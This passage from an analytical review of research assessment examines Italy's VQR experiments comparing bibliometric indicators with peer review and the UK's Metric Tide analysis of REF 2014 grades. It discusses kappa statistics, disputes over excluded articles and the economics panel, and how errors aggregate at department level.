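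The second experiment sampled 7,667 of 77,159 articles and began after the assessment had finished. This time the reviewers knew they were in an experiment, and some refused to take part, which left 503 articles without a peer grade. In medicine 15% of the sample went unreviewed, and in industrial and information engineering 12%, compared with 1% in physics. Baccini and colleagues tested whether such differences between fields could be due to chance and firmly rejected that explanation. They advise caution with every figure from the second experiment because nobody knows why the reviewers refused.

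ANVUR measured agreement by weighted kappa and based its preferred weights on the points awarded for each grade. The credit for a pair of grades was 1 minus the difference in points, so excellent against good earned 0.8, and acceptable against limited earned 0.5. (In 2016, before they had the raw data, Baccini and De Nicolao described the weights as fixed penalties, but the version given here is the one that reproduces ANVUR's results.) Baccini and colleagues object that a gap of two classes earns 0.5 at the top of the scale and only 0.2 at the bottom. But the difference in points is exactly what a department would gain or lose if the method changed, so it is a reasonable choice for testing whether the scores can be added together. ANVUR's weights tend to give higher kappas than linear weights. In agricultural and veterinary sciences, for example, kappa was 0.34 with ANVUR's weights and 0.28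 with linear ones.

In its 2013 report, ANVUR called the agreement between the two methods "more than adequate" and said it "fully justifies" using both. The overall kappa in that report was 0.38, later corrected to 0.34. ANVUR repeated the phrase "more than adequate" in all its reports on individual fields, including the one on industrial and information engineering, where kappa was 0.17. After the second experiment, ANVUR described the agreement more cautiously, as "modest but significant".

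ANVUR's second and more durable argument was based on the finding that kappa was generally lower between an article's two reviewers than between the algorithm and the final peer grade. Ancaiani and colleagues, who presented the first experiment in a 2015 journal article, concluded that combining indicators with peer review was more reliable than the usual practice of combining several reviewers.

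### Labels and dropped articles

Baccini and De Nicolao first challenged the labels used to describe the kappas. Outside economics and statistics, the kappas for subfields ranged from 0.09 in electronic engineering to 0.42 in informatics. Nearly all of these count as unacceptable, poor or at most fair under the published guidelines for kappa, none of which includes the label "adequate". This criticism has largely prevailed. Ancaiani and colleagues had themselves described the average as "poor to fair", although they also argued that there was "fundamental agreement" merely because every kappa was statistically different from zero.

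In *A letter on Ancaiani et al. 'Evaluating scientific research in Italy'*, Baccini and De Nicolao (2017) pointed out that ANVUR had left 1,602 inconclusive articles out of its sample of 9,199 when it calculated its kappas, and had not mentioned this in its reports. The exclusions removed 31% of the sample in mathematics and informatics and 12% in civil engineering, but none in economics and statistics. Baccini and De Nicolao suspected that articles with conflicting indicators were also harder for reviewers to grade, so leaving them out would make agreement look better than it was.

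ANVUR's published counts support them, at least for the first experiment. The two reviewers differed by at least two classes on 26% of the omitted articles, compared with 20% of the others.

Benedetto, Cicero and colleagues (2017), in *Reply to the letter on Ancaiani et al*, held that none of the criticism weakened the main results of the original analysis "in any substantial way". They argued that the reduced sample was still fully representative of the articles submitted, and that the algorithm's grades had much the same distribution in both. Baccini and De Nicolao (2017), in *Errors and secret data in the Italian research assessment exercise*, found that the sample column in the table behind the second claim added up to 9,199. The table therefore compared the population with the full random sample, including the inconclusive articles, and could not show whether leaving them out had changed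 anything. Even a sample with the right mix of fields and grades can lack the articles on which the methods would have disagreed.

Neither side could settle the matter in public because ANVUR had not released the data. Baccini and De Nicolao had asked for them in February 2014 and received no reply. Their letter therefore relied on published tables, which treated "inconclusive" as a fifth grade and allowed only an unweighted kappa. The resulting values, 0.07 to 0.15 in the sciences, are not comparable with ANVUR's. A new request in March 2019 succeeded within a month, and the 2020 reanalysis replaces those figures.

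With the inconclusive articles left out, Baccini and colleagues obtained the same kappas as ANVUR, apart from a few earlier errors. They then recalculated with those articles included, counting each as a complete disagreement between the two methods. The table shows both results, along with the agreement between the two reviewers on all the articles they graded.

| Field | First: indicators and review, inconclusive dropped | First: inconclusive as disagreement | First: two reviewers | Second: indicators and review, inconclusive dropped | Second: inconclusive as disagreement | Second: two reviewers |
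|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and informatics | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Physics | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Chemistry | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Earth sciences | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Biology | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medicine | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
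| Civil engineering | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Psychology | – | – | – | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Economics and statistics | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| All fields | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

(In two fields of the second experiment, counting these articles as disagreement raises kappa slightly, because it also lowers the agreement expected by chance.)

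The overall fall from 0.34 to 0.23 in the first experiment looks like a discovery about difficult articles, but it is mostly arithmetic. The two kappas imply that the average credit expected by chance was about 0.55. A kappa of 0.34 then corresponds to an observed credit of 0.55 + 0.34 × 0.45, or about 0.70. Giving no credit to 17.4% of the articles multiplies both figures by 0.826, which leaves about 0.58 observed and 0.45 by chance, and kappa becomes

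(0.58 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.23.

The reviewers' opinions of the inconclusive articles would have had little effect on the result. In the second experiment, the calculation also counts the 503 unreviewed articles as disagreements, although reviewers declined to read them and so gave no opinion to compare.

Dropping the inconclusive articles is easier to defend for ANVUR's own purpose than its critics allow. The algorithm never graded those articles in the real assessment, so the dual system only needed the two methods to agree on the rest. ANVUR should still have reported the omission. The omission matters much more to whether indicators could replace reviewers altogether, because the algorithm could not grade one article in six.

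Baccini and colleagues also report that reviewers agreed less on inconclusive articles than on others, as the critics had predicted. This was true in the first experiment, where the overall kappa between reviewers was 0.19 for inconclusive articles and 0.28 for the rest. In the second experiment, reviewers agreed more on the inconclusive articles in six of the ten fields that had any, so the pattern may not be general.

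### Do reviewers agree less with each other than with the algorithm?

By 2017 ANVUR's main defence was that reviewers agreed with the algorithm more, on average, than two reviewers of the same paper agreed with each other. Benedetto and colleagues stressed this point in a passage that Baccini and De Nicolao quote in their reply. ANVUR claimed in its report on the second experiment that this was "always" so. But in the report's own figures, reviewers agreed with each other very slightly more in two areas, psychology and economics and statistics.

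Whether the algorithm agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other depends on how the analyst treats the inconclusive articles. If the analyst excludes them for both pairs, agreement is higher between the algorithm and reviewers, at 0.34 against 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.26 against 0.24 in the second. If they count as disagreements between the algorithm and reviewers, agreement is higher between reviewers, at 0.27 against 0.23 and 0.24 against 0.21. Baccini and colleagues use the latter comparison to reject ANVUR's claim, but it treats the algorithm and the reviewers differently. Reviewers had to grade every article they reviewed, whereas the algorithm could leave an article undecided, and the calculation counted each undecided article as a complete disagreement. Reviewers' agreement would also have fallen if they had been able to answer "cannot decide" and those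 answers had been counted the same way.

ANVUR's version has a different flaw, which Baccini and De Nicolao pointed out in *Errors and secret data*. It compares the algorithm with the merged grade of two reviewers, but compares each reviewer only with the other. Merging cancels some of the individual reviewers' errors, so the merged grade is easier to agree with. Baccini and De Nicolao suggested comparing each reviewer with the merged grade instead, but this would favour the reviewers, since each one's grade is part of the merged grade.

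A rough calculation shows how much the merging could matter. For correlations, if two reviewers correlate at r, and an indicator correlates at c with each of them, then its correlation with their average is

c × √(2 / (1 + r)).

When two reviewers' grades correlate at 0.28, averaging them raises the indicator's correlation with peer review by a factor of 1.25. Kappa behaves only approximately like a correlation, but treating it as one lowers the algorithm's 0.34 in the first experiment to about 0.27 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.28 between two reviewers. In the second experiment, the figures are about 0.21 and 0.24. By this estimate, the algorithm agreed with a reviewer about as well as another reviewer would have, or slightly worse. The released data include both reviewers' separate grades, so anyone can calculate this agreement directly.

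Even so, this would be an uncomfortable result for defenders of peer review, because two experts who could both see an article's citations and journal still agreed only weakly about its grade. That doesn't justify Ancaiani and colleagues' conclusion that mixing indicators with reviews is more reliable. An algorithm and a reviewer may agree because both follow the journal's reputation, in which case averaging their grades would not remove the error they share.

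### The dispute over economics and statistics

Economics and statistics was the only field with a fairly high kappa, 0.54. Baccini and De Nicolao used the other nine fields to predict the range for a tenth field's kappa, allowing a wider range for smaller samples, and found that economics fell well outside the 95% range. The critics looked for an explanation in the procedure because economists are not known for agreeing on how to evaluate work in their field.

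The experiment in economics differed from those in the sciences in several ways. Referees in economics had the panel's list of ranked journals. The panel had announced that it would grade articles in listed journals by bibliometrics and send only a sample of them to referees as well, so a referee who received such an article could infer that it was part of the experiment. The referee also knew the journal's class, which in most cases was the grade that the review would be compared with. In the sciences, a formula usually combined the two reviewers' grades, but in economics the two panel members who had chosen the reviewers formed a "consensus group" and settled the final grade. These members belonged to the panel that had ranked the journals.

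The two reviewers put only 264 of the 590 articles in the same class, so consensus groups had to resolve the other 326. The final grade matched the bibliometric one for 311 articles. Baccini and De Nicolao calculated that the reviewers had disagreed on at least 64 of these 311, even if every grade the reviewers agreed on matched the bibliometric one. Baccini and De Nicolao called the economics experiment "fatally flawed".

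Bertocchi and four colleagues, all of whom had worked on the economics assessment, replied in *Comment to* (2016). They argued that the critics were wrong to compare fields because the VQR was never meant for that. Economics lies between the sciences, which publish in journals that the databases cover, and the humanities, which often do not. The panel of 36 had therefore chosen its own approach, with more robust journal indicators and no penalty for articles with few citations. Bertocchi and colleagues also complained that the critics had ignored the tests for systematic differences between the two methods.

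That complaint has some force, since the dual system most needed the two methods to give equal averages. In economics, the published counts give an average of 0.56 points by bibliometrics and 0.54 by peer review. The algorithm rated 198 articles excellent and the reviewers rated 116, but the reviewers made up for most of this by rating more articles good. The choice of method would have made little difference to an economics department's total, provided that the differences were spread evenly across departments.

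Bertocchi and colleagues questioned whether referees knew they were in an experiment. They replied that referees in economics had also graded 1,135 articles from outside the experiment, and that citations could change an article's final bibliometric grade. Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), in *Reply to the comment of Bertocchi et al*, answered that those other articles came from journals missing from the list, so a referee with the list could easily tell the two groups apart. They seem to be right about that, although the possible upgrade for citations left the exact grade uncertain by one class.

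The sharpest disagreement was about how many grades the panel itself had decided. Bertocchi and colleagues put the number at no more than 15, not 326. They explained that the consensus group used the average of the two reviewers' scores by default and could never go outside the range between them. If one reviewer said excellent and the other good, the final grade had to be one of those two. The group could effectively grade the paper itself only when the reviewers chose opposite ends of the scale, which happened 15 times.

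The consensus groups had full discretion in 15 cases and some discretion in up to 326. Some discretion is enough to affect kappa, because if the journal is in the top class and the reviewers split between excellent and good, the group can choose a grade within the permitted range that either matches the journal's class or doesn't. The rule does not show how often the groups departed from the default. Other fields used consensus groups less often. Agricultural and veterinary sciences formed them for 938 of 9,878 outputs and industrial and information engineering for 1,610 of 7,500, while economics and statistics formed one for each of its 6,277 reviewed outputs.

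Baccini and De Nicolao had also written that panel members could have chosen reviewers who were likely to agree with the ranking. Bertocchi and colleagues took this as an attack on their integrity and replied that nobody could have coordinated 36 researchers on three continents and more than 700 referees, half of them working outside Italy. Baccini and De Nicolao said they had no evidence of manipulation and were objecting to a design that could not rule it out. Their objection to the design is fair, but their phrase "manipulated experiment" made it easy to misunderstand them.

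Their explanation also has a weakness, because economic history went through the same procedure as the rest of economics but had a kappa of only 0.29. Baccini and De Nicolao suggest that the panel had too few specialists to choose suitable referees, but this is a guess, and the subfield contributed only 37 articles.

The 0.54 was a correction of the 0.61 that ANVUR's main report had given for the field. Benedetto and colleagues attributed the difference to an editing error and maintained that all fields had used the same weights and protocol. Baccini and De Nicolao had already shown that 0.61 is exactly the result of a more lenient set of weights, which ANVUR had printed in its report under the same name. The claim about a common protocol is also hard to reconcile with Bertocchi and colleagues' defence of the economics panel, which was that it had deliberately done things differently.

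The second experiment came close to testing the critics' explanation, because economics now followed the same protocol as the other fields. Kappa in economics fell by 0.23, to 0.31. The change to five grades probably accounts for some of this fall, since kappa also dropped in mathematics, biology and medicine, but only by about 0.1.

In economics, agreement between reviewers fell only from 0.39 in the first experiment to 0.31 in the second. In the first, the final grade agreed with the journal ranking much better than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.54 against 0.39), but in the second it agreed no better. According to a passage that Baccini and De Nicolao quote from ANVUR's second report, the first experiment used the panels' final evaluation, not a simple arithmetic combination of the reviewers' scores. One would expect this pattern if the consensus groups had been pulling final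 grades towards the journal ranking. It does not prove that they did, or that anyone did so on purpose, since panel members who had ranked the journals presumably believed in their ranking.

### The effect of showing reviewers the indicators

In both experiments, reviewers in every field could see indicators for the articles they graded. Bertocchi and colleagues acknowledge the consequence for economics, repeating a passage from their earlier article on the experiment that says the two assessments "are not independent" and that they could say nothing about the underlying factors linking them. The earlier article nevertheless concluded that agencies "could feel confident" about using bibliometrics and expect results highly correlated with those of informed peer review. This conclusion may hold for reviewers who can see the journal ranking, but there is no assurance that it holds for reviewers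 who judge only the text.

Neither experiment included reviewers who worked without the indicators, so it is unknown how much the indicators raised agreement. The best hint is that economics reviewers agreed with each other more than reviewers in any other field did, in both experiments. They had the simplest information, a list that assigned every journal to a class, and Baccini and colleagues suspect that many of them used it as a criterion. But economists may just share a view of which journals are good, one they would have applied without a list.

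Reviewers in the sciences had citation counts and impact factors but not the table that converted them into a grade, so they could not easily have copied the algorithm. Kappa between the algorithm's grades and the reviewers' was no higher than 0.35 in any of these fields. Reviewers without the indicators would probably have agreed with the algorithm even less, so the Italian figures likely overstate how well indicators match independent judgment.

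Bertocchi and colleagues proposed that a later round use anonymised articles, with no journal or author names, though they saw that this would be difficult. Someone would have to obtain the pre-publication texts, and specialists would recognise many of them anyway. ANVUR could have run a simpler test by withholding the citation counts and journal indicators from a random half of the reviewers. That would have measured only part of the effect, since those reviewers would still have seen the journal's name.

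## The Metric Tide review of 2015 and the grades of single papers

British researchers had no data comparable to Italy's until July 2015, when HEFCE published a comparison of indicators with the confidential REF 2014 grades of single papers. HEFCE's analysts had made the comparison for the Independent Review of the Role of Metrics in Research Assessment and Management, whose report was titled *The Metric Tide*. David Willetts, then minister for universities and science, had announced the review in April 2014. James Wilsdon, a professor of science and democracy at the University of Sussex, chaired it. The twelve other members included the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, staff of research funders, and the bibliometrics specialists Mike Thelwall and Paul Wouters.

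Wilsdon's group spent 15 months gathering evidence, which it set out in the main report, also published by HEFCE. The group received 153 responses to a public call, 67 of them from higher education institutions. It held six workshops and met REF panel members in focus groups, and Thelwall and Wouters surveyed the literature. HEFCE had a stake in the outcome as one of the four funding bodies that manage the REF. It also supplied the review's secretariat, and its head of research policy sat in the group. Nothing suggests that HEFCE's role affected the statistics, but outsiders can't check them because they don't have the paper-level grades.

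### What the grades were compared with

The REF 2014 panels had graded 191,150 outputs, counting some long works twice. HEFCE could link 149,670 of them, or 78%, to data from Elsevier, the publisher that owns the Scopus citation database. Linking an output required a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that publishers assign to most journal articles but to far fewer books. A paper that several authors had submitted appeared once for each submission, with the grade it received in that submission.

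Elsevier supplied 15 indicators. Ten came from publication records and covered citations, journals and authorship. Most of the other five measured online use, such as tweets, downloads and bookmarks in Mendeley, a program researchers use to store references. None of the 13 numerical indicators had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the grades. The table gives the correlations for the main indicators, with the sign reversed for the citation percentile so that a higher figure always means closer agreement.

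| Indicator | All papers | 2008 papers | 2013 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal rank (SJR) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Journal citations adjusted for field (SNIP) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Citation percentile | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Field-normalised citations | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Google Scholar citations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Citation count | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Mendeley bookmarks | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
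| Number of authors | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tweets | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Journal rank had the strongest overall agreement with peer review grades, even though it cannot distinguish between papers in the same journal. Part of its lead comes from missing data. HEFCE had journal ranks for only 235 of the 24,415 papers from 2013, the year with the weakest agreement, so the overall figure for journal rank leaves out nearly all of that year's papers. Among 2008 papers, a paper's own citations agreed slightly better with its grade than the journal's rank did.

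Field normalisation also made little difference within any single year, when the correlation for normalised citations was within 0.02 of the one for plain counts. Its advantage in the first column seems to come from mixing the years, because plain counts favour older papers. Normalising for field may still matter a good deal within particular subjects, as it did in mathematics.

### Recent papers

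The correlation between citation count and grade fell with each publication year, from 0.38 for papers published in 2008 to 0.30 for 2011, 0.25 for 2012 and 0.15 for 2013. Newer papers had fewer citations because other researchers need time to read a paper and then finish and publish work that cites it. The median was 17 citations for 2008 papers but 4 across all years. With counts this low, one or two extra citations can move a paper far up the ranking, and it may have them only because it came out in January instead of December.

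HEFCE did not restrict its Google Scholar counts to the REF's dates, so papers had longer to collect citations. For 2013 papers, these counts correlated with the grades at 0.25, compared with 0.15 for the Scopus counts. For 2008 papers, the correlation was slightly lower than for Scopus. The extra time may explain some of the difference for 2013 papers, but Google Scholar also covers more kinds of documents, which may explain some of it too.

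Hindsight may also help explain why older papers show better agreement. By 2014, panel members would often have known which papers from 2008 had changed the field, and could hardly have ignored this while reading them. For a paper from late 2013, they had little information beyond the text and the name of the journal. Some of the fall in agreement between 2008 and 2013 could therefore come from the grades rather than the citations.

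A funder could avoid the problem by grading only old work, but it would then be paying universities for what they did many years ago. Papers from 2012 and 2013 made up 35% of HEFCE's sample, but the results by field come only from the 2008 papers, which made up about 14%. HEFCE warns that these correlations are probably the highest its data could give.

### Where the methods part by field

| Field | 2008 papers | Correlation of citation count with grade | Precision | Sensitivity | Outputs linked, all years |
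|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Medicine | 2,070 | 0.68 | 48.8% | 93.3% | 99% |
| Chemistry | 815 | 0.61 | 52.1% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Physics | 1,225 | 0.61 | 51.2% | 86.8% | 99% |
| Biological Sciences | 1,400 | 0.59 | 63.3% | 76.8% | 99% |
| Computer Science and Informatics | 1,035 | 0.48 | 70.4% | 33.1% | 91% |
| Economics and Econometrics | 275 | 0.33 | 78.9% | 16.9% | 91% |
| Mathematical Sciences | 830 | 0.29 | 49.4% | 21.4% | 93% |
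| General Engineering | 1,330 | 0.24 | 30.5% | 23.5% | 97% |
| History | 245 | 0.15 | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Law | 240 | 0.11 | 25.0% | 1.9% | 41% |
| Philosophy | 115 | −0.09 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The overall correlation for 2008 papers was 0.38, but correlations in individual fields ranged from 0.68 to below zero. Citations and grades agreed better in clinical medicine than they did for single papers in any field of Italy's VTR, where the highest correlation was 0.40. In law they barely agreed. The correlation for philosophy was negative, but with 115 papers, chance alone would often produce one that far from zero, so it does not show that philosophers mark down work that others cite.

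Precision and sensitivity are harder to compare across fields than the correlations, because HEFCE appears to have used the cut-off from the earlier worked example, 41 citations, for every field. Sensitivity divided by precision gives the number of papers the rule picks for each one that the panel gave four stars, which is 1.9 in clinical medicine, 0.4 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in law. The rule would therefore give far more top grades than the panel did in clinical medicine, and almost none in law. A separate cut-off for each field would correct the number of top grades but would not change the correlations, which depend only on the order of the papers within a field.

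HEFCE also tested a stricter rule, which predicted four stars only for papers in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. This rule gave fewer false positives but missed more four-star papers. It picked out 1,745 papers from 2008, of which 1,235 had four stars, a precision of 70.7%, but it found only about a quarter of all the four-star papers. HEFCE's summary puts the rate of false positives at one in four "in the best-case scenario". This slightly overstates the best-case rate, since the top 1% rule was wrong about one paper in six in biological sciences.

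### What coverage explains

After its 2009 pilot, HEFCE had blamed uneven results mainly on databases that left out much of a field's work. The new figures support this for the humanities. HEFCE could link only 17% of outputs in classics, 21% in art and design and 28% in English. Scholars in these fields write many books and chapters, but journal articles can also be hard to link. In law, 61% of outputs were journal articles, and more than a third of those had no DOI, so even an assessment that used metrics only for articles would have missed much of what legal scholars publish.

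A funder couldn't assume that outputs with missing data were as good as the rest. Even in the sciences, where HEFCE had data on nearly all outputs, those without certain indicators earned four stars at a significantly different rate from the others.

The correlations were only 0.29 in mathematics and 0.24 in general engineering, even though HEFCE linked 93% and 97% of outputs in those fields, so poor coverage doesn't explain them. Mathematicians cite sparingly. Wilsdon's group notes that the top mathematics journals have impact factors of about 3, compared with 30 in cell biology. Citation habits also differ between branches of mathematics, which may be why the correlation was higher for normalised citations, at 0.35. In engineering, REF panel members told the group that citations may be a poor guide to applied research. Other engineers may use a good design without writing a paper that cites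 it, and better databases will not capture that use.

### The panels that saw citation counts

Some of the agreement may have arisen because some panels looked at citations. According to HEFCE's main report, 11 of the 36 panels asked for citation data, most of them in the life and physical sciences. The 11 included computer science and economics, which was the only social science panel to use the data. No arts and humanities panel did. The REF team gave the panels each paper's citation count from Scopus, along with typical figures for the field and year. It told them to rely mainly on their own reading and not to consult impact factors or other journal metrics.

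Panel members told Wilsdon's group that they had used citation counts mostly for borderline papers or to settle disagreements. The medical and life science panels said they had counted citations only in a paper's favour. If so, the counts had little effect on the grades. But most of the panels that had the data were in the broad areas with the highest correlations, and no panel graded papers both with and without the counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

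Economics is the most puzzling case because the panel's grades correlated more strongly with journal rank (0.75) than with citations (0.33), even though the panel had citation counts and was forbidden to use journal metrics. The correlation with journal rank was the highest HEFCE found for any indicator in any field. The sample was only about 265 papers, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

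Italy's first VQR experiment had also found unusually close agreement between grades and journal rankings in economics, where the referees could see a ranked list of journals. The British panel had no official list. HEFCE's data fit two explanations for the agreement in Britain. Economists may already know and agree on which journals are best, so telling them to ignore the ranking would have had little effect. Alternatively, the journals' editors and the panel may independently judge papers by the same standards.

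### Women and early-career researchers

HEFCE also tested whether women and early-career researchers got the same grades as others whose papers had similar indicators. It used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether a paper got four stars. The model accounted for the year of publication and several indicators, including Google Scholar citations, journal rank and the number of authors.

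In psychology, computer science, architecture and economics, women were less likely to get four stars than men with the same indicators. In economics, women's odds were about 0.6 times men's. If a man's paper had a 30% chance of four stars, a woman's paper with the same indicators would have had about a 20% chance. In economics and in social work and social policy, early-career researchers did worse than others with the same indicators.

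HEFCE ran the test in 36 fields, and the model gave no result in two of them. At the 1% significance level HEFCE used, chance would produce on average about one false result in every three such sets of tests, so four differences in the same direction are probably not due to chance. But the pattern doesn't hold for research as a whole. Across all fields, before any adjustment, early-career researchers got four stars slightly more often than others (23% against 21%).

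Concluding that the panels were biased requires assuming that the indicators measure quality equally well for everyone. HEFCE makes this assumption openly, saying that the metrics "are assumed to be a proxy for quality". The rest of its report casts some doubt on the assumption, because it shows that the same metrics correlate only weakly with the grades.

A gap could appear even if both the panels and the indicators were fair. One group might have submitted fewer outstanding papers than another, perhaps because its members had less time for research or because universities selected their work differently. If a paper from each group has the same number of citations, the first group's paper is more likely to owe its citations to luck, because citations are partly luck and outstanding papers are rarer in that group. Fair readers would then give it a lower grade on average. The weaker the link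 between an indicator and quality, the more of this gap remains after adjusting for the indicator. Differences between specialities within a field could have a similar effect.

The indicators may also be unfair to women, though the best-known evidence for this makes HEFCE's finding look worse for the panels. A study of nearly 5.5 million papers by Sugimoto and colleagues, which Wilsdon's group cites, found that in the most productive countries papers with women in the leading author positions received fewer citations than those with men. If women's work deserves more citations than it gets, a woman's paper with as many citations as a man's should be better on average and earn a higher grade, but HEFCE found that such papers earned lower grades in four fields. To separate unfair grading from unfair indicators, someone would have to ask reviewers to grade the same papers with and without the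 authors' names.

Grades were at different levels for women and early-career researchers. The analysts also checked whether any indicator predicted grades better for one group than another, and found no consistent pattern. HEFCE's main report confuses these two findings when it refers to differences "in the correlation with REF scores" for women and early-career researchers.

### What the correlations settle

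HEFCE's figures strongly suggest that no single indicator would have given individual papers the grades that the REF panels gave them, even in clinical medicine. They don't show which grades were right, or how many would have changed if a second panel had read the same papers. They also provide little information about departments, the level at which money is distributed. Traag and Waltman later objected to the review's use of single papers for that reason.

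HEFCE also did not settle whether a combination of indicators would do better. It built models with many indicators at once and published the weight of each, but gave precision and sensitivity only for individual indicators. Journal rank and Google Scholar citations both helped to predict four-star papers in at least half of the fields, so a combined score would probably do better than either alone, though it is unclear by how much.

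The analysts wrote that the statistics did not "overwhelmingly support" replacing peer review with metrics, and that the decision would have to be made case by case. Wilsdon's group went further. It concluded that it was "not currently feasible" to judge outputs with indicators alone, and doubted that any set of numbers could ever capture the judgments the REF panels make, though the correlations alone cannot justify that doubt.

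### Gaming, trust and cost

One of those arguments is that researchers may change their behaviour once a number determines funding. The correlations come from an exercise in which citations played a minor part. If citations had decided the grades, researchers would have had more reason to cite their friends or split one study into several papers, and the earlier correlations might no longer hold. This concern would apply even if HEFCE had found correlations of 0.9.

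The group's clearest example comes from Australia, where funding came to depend partly on how many papers universities published. Butler found that output rose sharply, especially in journals that were easier to get into, while the country's citation impact fell. This is good evidence against basing funding on the number of papers, but weaker evidence against citation indicators, which would have shown the decline. The group admits that there is still little research on how particular indicators are gamed.

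Peer review also changes behaviour. In a survey after the 1996 RAE, nearly half of the managers who responded thought the exercise had hindered interdisciplinary work. A study by Rafols and colleagues, which the group cites, concluded that citation indicators may suit such work better than peer review, because reviewers judge by the standards of their own discipline. The main argument for panels on this point is therefore that a reader can notice when an author has split one result into three papers, which a citation formula would count separately.

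The group also gave weight to academics' opinions. Most of those who sent evidence were sceptical about a larger role for metrics, and 26 responses, half of them from learned societies, argued that metrics must not replace peer review. An assessment needs universities' cooperation, so it would be difficult to run if researchers regarded it as illegitimate. But the respondents chose to take part, and many belong to the profession that does the reviewing. Their support shows that peer review is accepted, but doesn't show whether its judgements are accurate.

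Wilsdon's group listed the faults of peer review at length and did not claim that it was accurate: it is slow, expensive and inconsistent, it favours prestigious institutions, and it often fails to detect errors or fraud. The University of Southampton had argued in its response that metrics could be fairer because anyone can check how they produced a score. The group answered that peer review is the "least worst" system available.

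Many supporters of using more metrics argued mainly that it would cut costs, but the group was not persuaded that it would save much. In 2014, universities spent considerable effort checking and correcting the citation data. Choosing which staff and papers to submit was also expensive, and universities would still have to do it even if a computer calculated the grades.

The last argument was about diversity, of research as well as of people. A metric implies a definition of good research, and a funder that allocates money by it will tend to get more research of that kind. Citation counts suit journal articles in English that many other academics build on. They are much less useful for assessing a local history, a piece of music or a building, and they cannot reflect a new field's standards until the field has enough members to cite one another. A panel can allow for these limits, though its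 members also bring fixed ideas of what good work looks like.

### Support, not supplant

Wilsdon's group held that metrics should "support, not supplant" expert judgment. It recommended that panels in the next REF continue to see citation data where it was useful. It considered but advised against using metrics for quick assessments between full exercises held perhaps every ten years. If a department's result changed between a peer review and a metric-based update, nobody could tell whether its research had changed or only the method.

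The group proposed the term "responsible metrics" for good practice, and HEFCE's main report gives it five parts:

- robustness, or using the best available data;
- humility, or treating numbers as an aid to expert judgment;
- transparency, so that those being assessed can check the data and the calculation;
- diversity, or using a range of indicators that allows for differences between fields and careers;
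- reflexivity, or watching how indicators change behaviour and revising them in response.

Few people would oppose most of these principles, which leave users to decide how much weight to give a citation count. The Metric Tide was more specific in some of its 20 recommendations, such as that universities should not use impact factors or other journal metrics when they hire or promote people. It also recommended that every researcher in the next REF have an ORCID iD, a personal code that prevents databases from confusing authors with similar names, and that funders and universities extend DOIs to all research outputs, including book chapters and datasets. ORCID iDs would deal with the mistaken identities of HEFCE's 2009 pilot, and DOIs would deal with the unlinked outputs of 2015. Both would make metrics easier to use in the fields where they had been least practical.

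The group also called for a permanent forum of funders, universities and publishers to oversee the use of metrics, and promised an annual "Bad Metric" prize for the worst example. A second review of the subject followed in 2022.

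## Agreement at the level of institutions, and among reviewers themselves, 2017–2020

Published correlations between peer review and metrics range from about 0.3 for single papers to 0.97 for whole universities, according to *Science of science* (2022), a review of research on citations. HEFCE's figures in *The Metric Tide* are near the bottom of that range because they compare single papers. In 2019, Traag and Waltman argued that this was the wrong comparison for the REF, whose stated purpose is to assess "the quality of research in UK higher education institutions". The REF publishes results for institutions, and funding is based on those results. Traag and Waltman accepted that the low correlations are a good reason not to judge a single paper by its citations. But a department submits dozens or hundreds of papers, so its overall result based on citations might be right even if many of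 the papers are misjudged.

### When errors cancel

Take the error for a paper to be the gap between the grade its citations predict and the grade the panel gave it. (Calling it an error doesn't mean that the panel was right.) Suppose that these errors average zero and have variance s², and that the errors of any two papers from the same department have correlation c. The average error of a department with n papers then has variance

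s²[c + (1 − c)/n].

The variance of the mean over n papers is the sum of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of cs², divided by n², which simplifies to (1 − c)s²/n + cs². The first term shrinks as the department submits more papers, but the second stays the same.

With s² = 1 and n = 100, the variance is 0.01 if the errors are unrelated, so the typical error for the department is a tenth of that for a single paper. If c is 0.1, the variance is about 0.11 and the typical error is a third of that for a single paper. With 1,000 papers, the variance would fall to 0.001 if the errors are unrelated, but only to 0.10 if c is 0.1.

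An unrelated error might arise because a paper came out in January and had more time to collect citations, or because one reviewer was in a hurry. Shared errors have causes that affect much of a department's work. If a department specialises in a topic where people cite little, nearly all its papers will do worse on citations than in peer review. If the panel favours famous departments, it will score most of their papers too high. A strict panel also produces a shared error, but it lowers scores for every department in the field, and an analyst can correct for it.

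In a department of 100 papers, a small correlation of 0.1 between pairs of papers makes the variance eleven times larger than if the papers were uncorrelated. Agreement on departments can therefore be good or poor even when agreement on single papers is low, so researchers have to compare departments directly.

### Percentage points instead of correlations

For each department in REF 2014, Traag and Waltman compared the share of its outputs that got four stars with the share of its papers in the top 10% worldwide by citations. They matched 133,469 of the 190,962 outputs to Web of Science and counted citations only up to 2014, as a real assessment would have had to.

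To put the two shares on the same scale, they calculated an exchange rate for each field. Physics had 1,363 four-star papers and 2,769 in the top 10%, so each highly cited paper was worth 0.49 of a four-star paper. A physics department with half its papers in the top 10% would have a predicted four-star share of about 25%. They then took two medians across the departments in a field:

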